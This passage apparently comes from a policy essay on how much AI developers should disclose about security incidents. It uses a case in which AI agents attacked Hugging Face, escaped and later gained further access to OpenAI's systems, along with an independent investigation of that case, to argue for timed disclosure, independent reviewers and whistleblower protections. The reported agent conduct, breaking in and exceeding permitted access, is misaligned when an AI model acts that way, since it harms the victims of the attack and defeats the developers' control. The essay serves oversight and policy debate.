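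Publication can also help AI attackers. OpenAI expects many other models, including ones anyone can download, to become about as capable as those that attacked Hugging Face. A detailed public account of how the agents escaped could end up in the training data of later models, or an agent with internet access could look it up.

Secrecy may also persuade companies to share more. A developer that discovers a serious failure has little reason to tell its competitors if the report might reach customers or lawyers. The 2015 Act addresses this concern by limiting lawsuits and exempting information that companies share with the government from public records requests. In November, a coalition of 35 industry groups pressed Congress to extend these protections, as DiMolfetta reported in *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (2026). The groups represent companies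 that want to avoid lawsuits, so their warning isn't neutral evidence. Daniel's experience suggests that short lapses haven't done much damage, but it doesn't show what would happen if companies lost the protections permanently.

The case for secrecy is strongest for unfixed weaknesses and for details of how a developer detects intruders. It's much weaker for the fact that an incident happened, how long the developer took to notice it, or whether the developer met a deadline for repairs. An intelligence service could learn something from these facts, but they would be far more useful to people deciding whether to trust the developer.

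### Limiting the secrecy

A regulator could publish test results without the methods, as the NRC has done with its yearly totals of mock attacks. It should also state which category of attacker the testers imitated, how long they had and whether the security staff knew the testers were coming. Otherwise, readers couldn't tell whether a good result meant strong security or an easy test.

Many of the remaining details could be published after a delay. The Hugging Face case followed this pattern without any rule requiring it. The public learned of the break-in within days, who was responsible five days later, and most of the technical details by late August. But a delay can easily become permanent if the organisation with something to hide decides when it ends. A regulator could set a date for publishing each incident report and require the developer to give a specific reason for any extension.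 Security researchers often use a similar method with software companies, typically giving them 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it.

A company's reasons for its redactions help readers more if someone outside the company vouches for them. beSpacific (2026) reproduced the opening of the METR report, in which the investigators stated that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". California's law requires developers to describe their own redactions, but METR's statement is more reassuring because it came from outsiders who had seen the redacted material.

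Such a statement covers only the questions the reviewers were allowed to ask. OpenAI's agreement with METR limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration related to the attack, and almost all the data came from July 7 to 13. The investigators didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in or the company's planned repairs. Their remit also excluded events before and after that week, although agents gained further access to OpenAI's own systems after July 13. Greenblatt listed these limits publicly, so readers could see that METR hadn't confirmed OpenAI's account of the matters outside its review. Any independent reviewer should have to publish the limits of its investigation.

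The investigation also shows how much reviewers can learn in a short time. The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning. They took no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI had invited them, and a company that disliked the results could invite no one next time. Congress's auditors had a stronger position at the NRC, which couldn't cancel their work. An AI regulator could give cleared reviewers similar independence by choosing them itself, letting them decide which questions to ask, and guaranteeing that they could return to check the repairs.

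Employees may notice problems that no reviewer thinks to look for. Mitch and colleagues point out that former staff of leading AI developers have already described a lax approach to safety and security, and their proposed regime would protect whistleblowers. California's SB 53 already protects some employees who tell state or federal officials, or certain people inside the company, about serious dangers.

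That protection might not have been enough for David Orrik and his colleagues. They already worked for the NRC when it cancelled its mock attacks, and their objections had no effect until a newspaper reported the decision. An AI security law could let employees say publicly that a developer or regulator had stopped a test or ignored a deadline, while still forbidding them to reveal the weakness involved. It would also need to let them give the secret details to someone outside both organisations, such as a congressional committee or an inspector general.
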